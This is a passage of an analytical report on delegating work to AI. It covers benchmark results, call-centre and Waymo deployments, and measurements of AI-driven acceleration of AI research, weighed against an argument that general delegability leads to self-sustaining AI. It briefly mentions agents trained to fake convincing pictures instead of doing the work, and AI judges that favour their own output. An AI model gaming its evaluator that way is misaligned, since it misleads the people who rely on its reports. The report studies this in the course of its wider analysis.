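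Two Claude models met the standard Epoch AI expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. Work that is acceptable from a contractor can still be unacceptable from an employee.

AI had no successes partly because of how Epoch AI chose the tasks. It had dropped making basic charts from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. If a test drops each task once AI can do it, AI will always fail at the tasks that remain.

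The share of requirements met is also a poor guide to how close a task is to acceptance. Suppose acceptance depends on meeting ten requirements, and a model meets each with the same independent probability. It would meet all ten about 1% of the time if that probability were 65%, about 14% of the time at 82%, and about half the time at 93%. Real failures probably cluster on the hardest requirements, so these figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that acceptance rates could stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly.

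### Designing evaluations and scoring arguments

METR has tried to test judgement more directly. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task and saw it choose poor measures of success and prioritize the wrong information. In September, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.1 on a benchmark of conceptual reasoning and on Sunlight, a task in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report.

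The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included two more tests of judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI that METR's researchers might use, and METR's staff scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Accounts differ on how badly the models did in the first test. Newsroom America, summarising coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Faisal says the staff judged none good enough for METR to use. Faisal's claim is weaker, because a design can contain a useful idea without being fit for use.

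Both accounts also report that Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar". If the bar was usefulness, at least one design should have been slightly useful, but a lower bar would be compatible with METR's rejection of the designs. On their usefulness, the accounts agree only that METR would not use any of the AI-designed evaluations as they stood. It is unclear whether any of them helped its researchers.

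The difference matters for delegation, because one good idea among ten unusable designs may still save a researcher time.

### Why checkable work may improve faster

People often attribute AI's weak judgement to how companies train it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America notes that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction.

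Computers can score attempts much faster than experts can. A test that runs in one minute can score 1,440 attempts a day on a single computer. GDPval's experts took 109 minutes to review an attempt, so one person could score about four in a working day. If the only real test of a research direction is a year of research, the company will have replaced the model long before the score arrives.

Companies could use an AI judge to supply the missing scores, but the bathroom project suggests that if the judge rewards a convincing picture without opening the 3D model, training will encourage the agent to fake pictures. Still, training mostly depends on which attempts are judged better than others, and the RLI's judge was good at ranking AI models. Ranking several attempts at one project is harder, since they may all look alike, and the RLI results don't test it.

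Models did best at coding and data analysis in Epoch AI's results, which fits the explanation, but those tasks also had clearer instructions. An unclear request would be hard for an AI even if training had rewarded judgement as often as code, so the results don't establish that training is the cause.

Those who expect judgement to improve can point out that scores on hard-to-check work are rising too. METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" on designing evaluations, and a year later Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". Epoch AI's highest average rose from 65% to 82% between two rounds a month apart, though the rounds may not be fully comparable. The RLI's best rate on projects that only people can judge properly rose sixfold in less than a year.

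Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) provide broader evidence in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on over 6,000 text tasks from O\*NET. They mostly saw steady improvement across many tasks at once and found little evidence of sudden jumps. If progress depended on automatic checks, one might instead expect jumps in a few kinds of work and little change elsewhere. However, they included only text tasks that language models could plausibly address, which leaves out much of what agents fail at on the RLI.

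These results make it unlikely that judgement has stopped improving, but they don't show that it is improving as fast as coding. METR has few judgement tasks, and because they are graded in words, there is no obvious way to calculate a rate of improvement. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### How much whole work people can delegate

The share of assignments that AI can finish to an acceptable standard depends heavily on the kind of work. It is probably more than half for clearly specified office documents, given that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of GDPval comparisons a year ago. It is also probably more than half for basic charts, much coding and some data analysis, though a person still needs to check them. The share was about one in six for freelance projects in July 2026 and may be higher now. It is close to zero for planning research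 or designing an evaluation.

Delegation can save time at lower success rates than these, down to about 27% on GDPval, where checking the work takes about 27% as long as doing it. If the same ratio holds for freelance projects, checking the median project takes about 3.1 hours. A success rate of 15.8% would then be too low to save time if a person has to redo every failure from the start.

It may be high enough if people can repair the failures. Let r be the hours that an average repair takes. Delegation saves time when

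v + (1 − p)r < h.

With h = 11.5, v = 3.1 and p = 0.158, r has to be less than about ten hours. Repairing rejected work would therefore only need to take a professional about an hour and a half less than starting afresh. The RLI doesn't measure repair times, so we can't tell from it whether most freelance projects are already delegable or very few are.

The price of the AI also matters here, unlike in most office work. If every attempt used Fable 5's full $150 limit, each acceptable project would cost about $950, while the average project price is about $600. The true cost is lower because most attempts stay under the limit and buyers can avoid the kinds of project that AI usually fails. But on a typical $200 project, one expensive failed attempt could use up most of the saving.

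These figures weaken the first premise of the delegation argument, that an AI to which people can delegate work in general can do nearly any task a remote worker does. Most assignments could become worth delegating while AI still failed more than half of them. The premise is safer under the strong sense of general delegability, which would include research planning and the other work AI now does worst.

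An AI that can do each task in a job may still be unable to do the whole job without people, contrary to the third premise. Brand and Burnham warn that even high scores on self-contained tasks would not imply that AI could take over a profession from end to end. Somebody has to decide which assignments to set and which results to accept, and AI has a poor record as a judge. The RLI's automated judge accepted two to three times as many projects as people did, GPT-6 Astra mistook its own error for a discovery, and in Epoch AI's November trial models preferred their own output to better human work. An AI with these weaknesses could complete many assignments for an employer and still be unable to run the employer's business, because it would accept its own worst mistakes.

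## Call centres and driverless taxis: delegation in practice

Companies already delegate customer service and taxi driving to AI on a large scale. Both usefully complement benchmarks because the customers are real, and a company that delegates too much loses money or has to bring people back.

### A customer call, step by step

Suppose a customer calls her bank and asks it to cancel a $30 late fee. Dealing with the call can take five steps:

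1. Identify the caller, for example with a one-time code.
2. Find the rule. This bank cancels one late fee per customer per year.
3. Act in the system by reversing the fee.
4. Handle the exception. The customer already had a fee cancelled in March, but she missed this payment because she was in hospital.
5. Pass the case on to someone who may decide it, with a summary so that she doesn't have to explain everything again.

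Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, divides customer service between AI, fixed procedures and people. According to *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026), a central AI agent works out what the customer wants and decides where to send the request. A chatbot answers simple questions, first looking up the current text if the answer is in public information. Regulated matters, such as fraud disputes, follow a defined path. If a customer's words suggest she is vulnerable, a human specialist takes over, and an AI assistant supplies a summary and suggests replies.

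Under this system, AI would probably find the rule on late fees and write the summary, while a person would decide what to do about the hospital stay. Either could reverse the fee, depending on how much the bank lets the AI change.

Some companies have AI carry out a task but leave the decision to an employee. An adviser at the cosmetics company L'Oréal who wanted to give a customer a discount code used to spend ten minutes clicking through about 15 screens. According to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026), the adviser now types a prompt instead, but still decides who gets a code.

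The AI has to recognise the exception itself before it can pass the case to a specialist. If it overlooks the hospital stay, it will correctly apply the one-fee rule, refuse the request and close the case without a specialist seeing it. An AI that passes on every doubtful case avoids this mistake but saves the bank less time.

An AI that gets each of the five steps in a call right 98% of the time would handle only about 90% of calls correctly, if its errors were independent.

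Customer service is unusual in that the customer does much of the checking, which makes delegation attractive even at such rates. She usually notices if the fee is still on her statement, and the bank doesn't pay for her time. A company that applies the rule for when delegation saves time will therefore count only its own staff's hours. It may profit from a chatbot that takes up more of people's time overall, counting the twenty minutes a customer spends arguing with it.

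### AI help for 5,000 agents

The best-known study of AI in call centres, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), measured how much AI helped workers who still answered every customer themselves. It followed 5,172 customer-support workers whose employer gave them an AI assistant at different times. The assistant suggested replies, and the workers chose whether to use them. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average.

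Each issue therefore took about 13% less time, far short of the halving that exposure ratings require. But the assistant used a language model several generations older than today's, so the study is weak evidence of how much current AI would help.

The distribution of the gains is more informative about delegation. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found evidence that the assistant helped agents learn and made their English more fluent.

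If beginners improve a lot by following the AI's suggestions, those suggestions are probably good enough for many ordinary calls, and a company could consider delegating those calls to the AI. The small decline among the best agents suggests that the AI sometimes proposed worse replies than they would have written themselves. But the study can't show how often the AI would have succeeded alone, because a person could always reject a bad suggestion.

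### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that AI could already do all the jobs people do.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive said that the company had put too much weight on cost, and that "what you end up having is lower quality". Fortune (2025) reported that Klarna would hire freelance service agents but would still not replace other employees who left. Klarna also relied on "the few thousand human agents" of outside contractors, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. If that means about 3,000 people, the AI had been doing roughly a fifth of the work when it was said to have replaced the service department.

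Many headlines called Klarna's hiring a retreat from AI, but Siemiatkowski denied that it was. OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* quotes him as saying the assistant handles about 1.3 million customer errands a month. Klarna could hire people and still give more work to AI, because the new hires were meant to replace outside contractors.

*Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that by February 2026 Klarna was recruiting its most enthusiastic customers to work part-time from home. AI answers the easy questions, and Siemiatkowski wants help from a person to become a "VIP experience". According to Customer Experience Dive, he still plans to reduce headcount and outsourcing in the long term. Klarna therefore reversed its claim that AI was good enough for everything, but it still delegates routine questions to AI.

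### Salesforce

The software company Salesforce made much deeper cuts. It put its own AI product, Agentforce, on its customer help site in early 2025. In late August its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast that the number of support staff had fallen from 9,000 to about 5,000, according to Outlook Business' *AI Agents Replaced 4,000 Customer Support Jobs at Salesforce*.

Salesforce cut 4,000 jobs partly through attrition and transfers. A spokesperson quoted in KTVU's *Salesforce cut 4,000 jobs due to AI, CEO Marc Benioff says* said that support cases had declined, the company no longer needed to replace support engineers who left, and hundreds had moved to other departments.

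Salesforce (2026) reported in April that Agentforce had handled 2.6 million conversations within a few months, resolved 63% of them, and left customers as satisfied as human agents did. The other 37% come to about 960,000 conversations. Salesforce sells Agentforce, so it has a strong reason to present the results favourably.

The trade publication SightsIn Plus gives a less favourable account. It reports that Salesforce has moved toward "deterministic" automation, which follows fixed rules and gives the same answer each time, because language models proved unreliable and failed to follow complex instructions. If this is right, Salesforce has moved some decisions from its AI to rule-based software, which also runs without the former support staff.

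### Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs, less than 2% of its 2,400 contact-centre staff, after introducing an AI voice bot. It reversed the decision the following month. The bank told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that it had not adequately considered "all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant.

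The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* gives the employees' side. According to the union, the bank said the bot had reduced the number of calls, when calls were increasing and the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer the phone. The union also says management admitted it had not properly considered that the increase would last for months.

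This was at least partly a failure to forecast demand, though it is often cited as a failure of AI. If a bot correctly handles 5,000 calls a day while the total rises from 45,000 to 50,000, the bank needs as many people as before, because they still have 45,000 calls to answer.

The bank has since given AI more work. In July 2026 it described the routing system above, which handles more than two million conversations a month, and reported that 84.6% of self-service messaging conversations in May were resolved within the messaging channel. The system could later support voice bots, and the bank plans to extend it beyond retail customers, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*.

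The bank has also cut jobs in other parts of the business, where most of the losses fell. The union counts more than 1,000 job cuts in 2026. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) describes rounds that mainly affected technology workers. The bank says more than 500 of the people affected moved to other roles.

In November, a parliamentary committee summoned the heads of Australia's four largest banks, with job cuts high on its agenda. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) cites a union estimate that more than 10,000 Australian banking jobs disappeared in two years, many because banks moved them abroad or gave the work to AI. The estimate doesn't separate the two causes, so it doesn't show how much work the banks delegated to AI.

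### Why resolving most conversations doesn't remove most of the work

AI may not do most of the work even where its resolution rate is 63% or 84.6%. One reason is that the rate often covers only part of a company's customer contacts. Commonwealth Bank's 84.6% excludes phone calls, and its contact centre receives about 50,000 of those a day, or 1.5 million a month. If the two million conversations include these calls, about half a million are messaging conversations. Resolved messaging conversations would then be about a fifth of the total, or less if some messaging conversations never involved self-service.

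The conversations that AI resolves are also the short ones. Suppose 600 of every 1,000 customers have a question that takes a person four minutes, and the other 400 have a problem that takes 15. AI that handles the 600 easy questions resolves 60% of conversations but saves only 40 of 140 hours of work, or 29%. The remaining staff have a harder job, since every call they take is one that AI couldn't resolve.

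Resolution is also hard to measure. A customer who gives up on a chatbot may look like one who got an answer, unless she calls back and the company links the two contacts.

### Fewer call-centre workers worldwide, more in the Philippines

Call-centre employment has so far fallen much less than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted when he said customer-support jobs would be "totally gone". Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts the number of call-centre workers worldwide 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters with no such decline. The latest quarter had the steepest fall.

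The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to rise and fall with other office employment. After the release of ChatGPT, it stalled or fell while other office employment kept growing. A general economic slowdown is therefore an unlikely cause, but other changes specific to call centres could be responsible, such as better apps that save customers from having to call.

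Outsourcing growth in the Philippines seems to contradict these figures. *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (Sellers, 2026) describes a sector that is still growing. *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites the industry association's figure of about 60,000 workers added in 2025.

Both can be true because the association's figure covers call centres and also firms that do other office work for foreign clients, such as payroll. Revelio Labs finds that other office work is still growing in middle-income countries, so much of the Philippine increase may come from that work rather than from answering calls.

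Even if all 60,000 new workers answered calls, the world total could still fall. If ten million people worked in call centres at the peak, a 5.3% decline would be a net loss of 530,000 jobs, which could happen if the Philippines added 60,000 while other countries lost 590,000.

AI may be moving jobs to the Philippines, because an AI assistant can make an agent in Manila a closer substitute for one in Ohio long before it can replace either of them. An earlier study found that automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that something similar may now be happening to labour, because companies can hire across borders more easily when language is less of an obstacle. The more fluent English that Brynjolfsson and colleagues observed fits this explanation.

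However, moving jobs abroad would leave the worldwide number roughly unchanged, so it can't by itself explain the 5.3% decline. Delegation to AI is a plausible cause of the rest. Large operators expect to delegate more. Revelio Labs cites the head of the outsourcing company TaskUs, who said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%.

### Eight successes in a row

Companies need an agent that handles the same request correctly for every customer who makes it. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built tau-bench to test this. An AI agent receives a shop's or airline's written policy and tools for changing its records, and another language model plays the customer. After the conversation, a program checks whether the records are correct. An agent that promises a refund but fails to enter it gets no credit.

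The agent attempts each task several times. If it succeeds on a given task with probability p, the chance of k successes in a row is pᵏ. The benchmark's repeated-success score, written pass^k, is the average of pᵏ over all tasks. For p = 0.9 and k = 8, pᵏ is about 43%. An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten is therefore more likely than not to fail at least one of eight customers with the same problem.

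The 43% figure assumes that the agent has a 90% chance of success on every task. An agent that always succeeded on 90% of tasks and always failed on the rest would have the same average, but its score for succeeding eight times in a row on the same task would also be 90%. For a given average success rate, the eight-in-a-row score is lowest when the chance of success is the same on every task.

Real agents fall between these extremes. GPT-4o, the strongest model in the original test, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row on only 2% of them. It actually did so on just under 25%, so it must have got some tasks right nearly every time.

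Single-attempt scores have since risen substantially. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 91.9% of shop tasks and 99.3% of telephone-company tasks on tau2-bench, a later version of the test. If attempts are independent, these averages imply that the model would complete the same task eight times in a row at least 51% of the time for shop tasks and 95% for telephone-company tasks. Current models are probably better.

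If an agent with a 99.3% success rate handled all of Commonwealth Bank's two million monthly conversations, about 14,000 would go wrong each month. The actual number might be higher, because real customers mumble, change their minds and leave out important facts more often than simulated ones do. But a call centre can tolerate a fair number of mistakes as long as customers can reach someone who will correct them.

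### Waymo's driverless taxis

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, delegates driving without anyone checking each manoeuvre. It has to rely on a very low rate of serious errors because a crash, unlike a call-centre error, can't be corrected in a follow-up call.

Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's November 2026 article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, the cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The evidence on deaths is much weaker because deaths are rare. American roads have a little over one per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have caused only about three over that distance.

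A driverless taxi trip closely parallels the steps of a customer call. The car follows the traffic rules by steering and braking. When it can't work out what to do, for example because a lorry has blocked the street, it can request help from staff at a remote centre. Waymo says that these staff answer the car's questions or suggest a path, and that the car still does the driving. In February 2026, the company told the US senator Edward Markey that about 70 of them were on duty at any time for a fleet of some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Some work in the Philippines.

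A driverless car can request help only if it detects that it needs it. In November 2026, several Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a California freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars were still running on city streets a week later.

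As the pause shows, people can also make delegation reliable by withdrawing the AI from situations it handles badly. Waymo can do this because it chooses which roads its cars use, and Klarna does something similar by giving its AI only the easy questions.

Waymo's cars also depend on people to repair and clean them. Even rare problems matter if nobody deals with them. If one ride in a thousand left a car stuck until a person helped, a fleet of 3,000 cars giving 500,000 rides a week would have about 500 such incidents a week, which 70 people on duty could easily handle. Without any people, nearly two thirds of the fleet would be stuck after six weeks.

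### What narrow delegation can establish

Call centres and driverless taxis show that people can delegate a great deal of work to AI systems that are far from able to sustain themselves. A company can delegate millions of conversations or rides to these systems while people still supply the power, repair the machines and handle the hard cases.

Driverless taxis can't refute the argument that general delegation leads to self-improvement and then to independence, because that argument concerns an AI to which people can delegate nearly all kinds of work, and these systems can only drive. Lifts have run without operators for decades, and nobody expected this to lead to self-improvement. Waymo's millions of rides are likewise evidence that people can delegate one kind of work to a machine that can't improve itself.

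AI call-centre agents come closer to testing whether AI that can do delegated work in general can also sustain itself, because companies build many of them on general language models, and closely related models also write software and help with AI research. These models already do a wide range of delegated work and still need people, so one might argue that general delegability can't imply independence. They also still fail at research planning and many freelance projects, so someone who thinks it does imply independence can reply that they aren't yet general enough.

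The length of the gap may depend on how much human effort it takes to turn a general model into a dependable agent for one job. If every job takes a lot of effort, people could eventually delegate most computer work to thousands of separately prepared systems, none of which could take on a new job by itself. General delegability in the weak sense would then arrive without an AI that could run its own research, and self-sustaining AI could still be a long way off.

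Commonwealth Bank's experience gives this possibility some support. For customer service alone, the bank and Microsoft spent two years developing the routing system, and the bank transferred nearly 700 chatbot topics to the new software. Engineers also had to build safeguards and decide when the AI should hand a customer to a person.

But some of that effort may have been temporary. The bank started while several of Microsoft's products were still new, and it had to replace a patchwork of old systems that would have slowed human newcomers too. A more capable model might read the bank's policies, learn its software and set up most of the routing itself. If the next bank needs two weeks instead of two years, and a hospital or law firm needs just as little time, the same general model will be taking on new kinds of work with little human preparation, which would bring it much closer to the kind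 of AI the argument is about.

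## How much AI research is delegated, and whether it feeds on itself

AI companies delegate much of their own research to the models they build. Their records provide evidence on two premises of the delegation argument that can't be tested on call centres or taxis. The first is that AI research consists of tasks a remote worker could do. The second is that the research produces AI that is enough of an improvement at doing research for the process to continue.

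### Five stages of a research project

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model learns mathematics faster if it sees easy problems first. Her project has five stages:

1. Choose the question, out of many she could have studied.
2. Design the experiment: how many models to train, how large, and which test will compare them.
3. Write the code that sorts the problems and trains the models.
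4. Run the training, and step in if a machine fails or a model stops learning.
5. Read the results and decide whether the company's next model should use the method.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sequence, with possible uses for AI at every stage. In one experiment it cites, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. In practice, though, people delegate the middle stages much more than the first and last.

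OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorted the output of the company's coding agents using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. In January the agents mostly wrote research code. By August they also gave much more technical help and monitored many more training runs. Several teams had held office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team ended them because agents now solved so many of these problems.

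OpenAI reports that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning was also still a minimal share of the agents' output, but that alone is weak evidence that people direct the research, because choosing a question takes fewer words than writing a program.

Coding is the stage with the clearest figures. AI generates about half of new code at Google, according to a 2026 figure from its parent company that Chan and colleagues cite. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Engineers there contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

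A 45-fold increase in code output is hard to convert into a gain in research speed. Thomas Kwa of METR supposes that each line of code requires a fixed amount of other work, such as thinking and reading results. If researchers used to spend half their time on that other work, even instant coding could only double their code output. The 45-fold increase therefore suggests that AI also speeds up the other work, or that people now ask for code they would once have thought not worth writing. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

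In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings. AI judges have tended to overrate AI's work, so the estimates may be too high, but a constant bias could not produce such a large increase.

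### How often agents succeed at research tasks

OpenAI's September post used an AI classifier to read sessions in which researchers gave tasks to agents. The classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded, and the analysis left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. A November follow-up with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), used an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

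| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success rate depends heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, they completed without help 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

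By the rule for when delegation saves time, a three-hour task with a 46% success rate is worth delegating if checking the result takes less than 83 minutes, or less than 45 minutes if the success rate is 25%. Most of this work can therefore probably be delegated, even though agents working alone fail at more than half of it. People also rescue many attempts, and in the six months before the September post, researchers intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

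The 46% applies only to tasks that researchers chose to delegate. Suppose an agent can do 30 of a researcher's 100 tasks. If she hands over tasks at random, it succeeds 30% of the time. If she has learned what it does well and hands over 50 tasks that include 25 of those 30, the same agent succeeds 50% of the time. Selection can also lower the rate, because people who trust an agent more give it harder work. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned, so the increase since March doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone.

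These figures partly support the second premise. AI research is largely made up of computer tasks, and agents can already take on many of them. But so far people still choose the questions and judge the results. These tasks may be among the exceptions that the weak sense of general delegability allows.

### Company data and extrapolated time horizons

Naam used the OpenAI data and data Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model to estimate the time horizon of agents inside each company, meaning the length of task they can finish 80% of the time. His results imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He compared these with horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For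 the best model from any company on 1 September, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's internal one.

OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check. If the two groups of tasks stand for tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints), the logistic curve that METR uses gives these values:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| β, the fall in log-odds per doubling of length | 0.69 | 0.46 |
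| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October estimate of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months while the 80% horizon hardly moved, which fits Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than forecasts implied. A curve fitted to two points is unreliable, and 16 minutes is far shorter than the tasks used to estimate it. But if the pattern is real, β has been falling in everyday research, whereas it seems to have stayed about the same on METR's tasks. The range of work that is worth delegating but needs checking would then be widening.

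Naam lists three objections that people have raised. The first is that ECI might not be the ideal measure. Benchmark scores aren't measured in units of time, so converting them to hours adds error. However, METR directly measured an 80% horizon of 66 minutes for GPT-5.2, five times Naam's estimate for the much newer models that OpenAI's researchers used in October.

Even if Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google, its lead can't explain the 33-fold gap, because that figure compares OpenAI's models with extrapolations for the same models. A lead could explain only the further increase from 33 to 133. That is a factor of four, or two doublings, which would take about seven months at the recent rate.

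The third objection is that some tasks may be impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault in a system the agent can't access, while METR bases its human times on people who succeeded. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the agents' success rate on the others would be 57.5% for the shorter group and about 44% for the longer one. The 80% horizon in the check above would rise from 16 minutes to about 44. That is a big correction, but much less than 33-fold. Benchmarks probably exaggerate how reliably agents do real research, though by less than Naam's largest ratios suggest.

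### METR's finding that progress has doubled

Success rates on tasks don't show whether AI research as a whole has become faster. METR staff examined this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

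The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of ECI. Since October 2025, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

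METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Outsiders therefore can't check METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. They also can't check its finding that no bottleneck is in sight, because Anthropic redacted that analysis too, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR took no payment, and Mowshowitz reports that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so bias probably doesn't explain the result.

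Anthropic had described its own progress more cautiously. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed this early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

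*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) suggests another explanation for the doubling, that Anthropic may simply have had the same one-time gain OpenAI had earlier. OpenAI's progress on ECI also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began to train reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning. Nobody credited coding agents with that jump, since they were not yet good enough. Anthropic showed no such jump until late 2025. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

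METR agrees that causes other than AI probably contributed to fast progress in late 2025, but thinks AI is the main reason progress is still fast. The public data can't easily settle this. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) fits these data well with one jump, at Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. A one-time change of training method should leave progress at a steady new rate, while AI that speeds up its own development could make the rate rise further, but a year of scores is too short to distinguish the two.

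### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI did double the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that, because better software is only one source of better models. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines effective compute as a single number that combines software and computing power. If a company doubles its computing power and its new methods need half as much for the same result, its effective compute quadruples.

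Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the speed-up in three steps:

1. METR found that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, so software has to supply it. If software normally supplies a share s of the growth in effective compute, doubling total growth requires software to improve 1 + 1/s times as fast. That is 3 times if s is a half and 2.5 times if s is two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, since AI may not account for the whole acceleration.
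2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress depends on the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by a factor of 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's rough estimate for today is tenfold.

Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold. A tenfold speed-up here means that each researcher does everything ten times as fast, including thinking and reading, which is a much larger gain than having ten times the staff.

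The result is very sensitive to METR's estimate. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast and s is a half, software has to improve 1.8 times as fast. The second step then gives a factor of about 3 instead of 9.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the assumption that only labour increased. A company whose researchers produce ideas faster has good reason to buy more computing power to test them. In the model he uses, which comes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, software progress is proportional to

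labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Labour has to rise 5.3-fold to make software progress 2.5 times as fast if compute stays on its old trend. If compute rises along with labour, labour only has to rise 2.5-fold. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

OpenAI's researchers seem to get much less than a tenfold benefit. The median researcher said in a survey that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents. If 60% of a team with agents does as much as a whole team without them, the agents multiply each person's labour by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Researchers would alternatively give up 30% of their compute, which implies a multiplier of only about 1.3 in the model above. These answers are rough guesses, and some researchers may have imagined falling back on older agents instead of having none.

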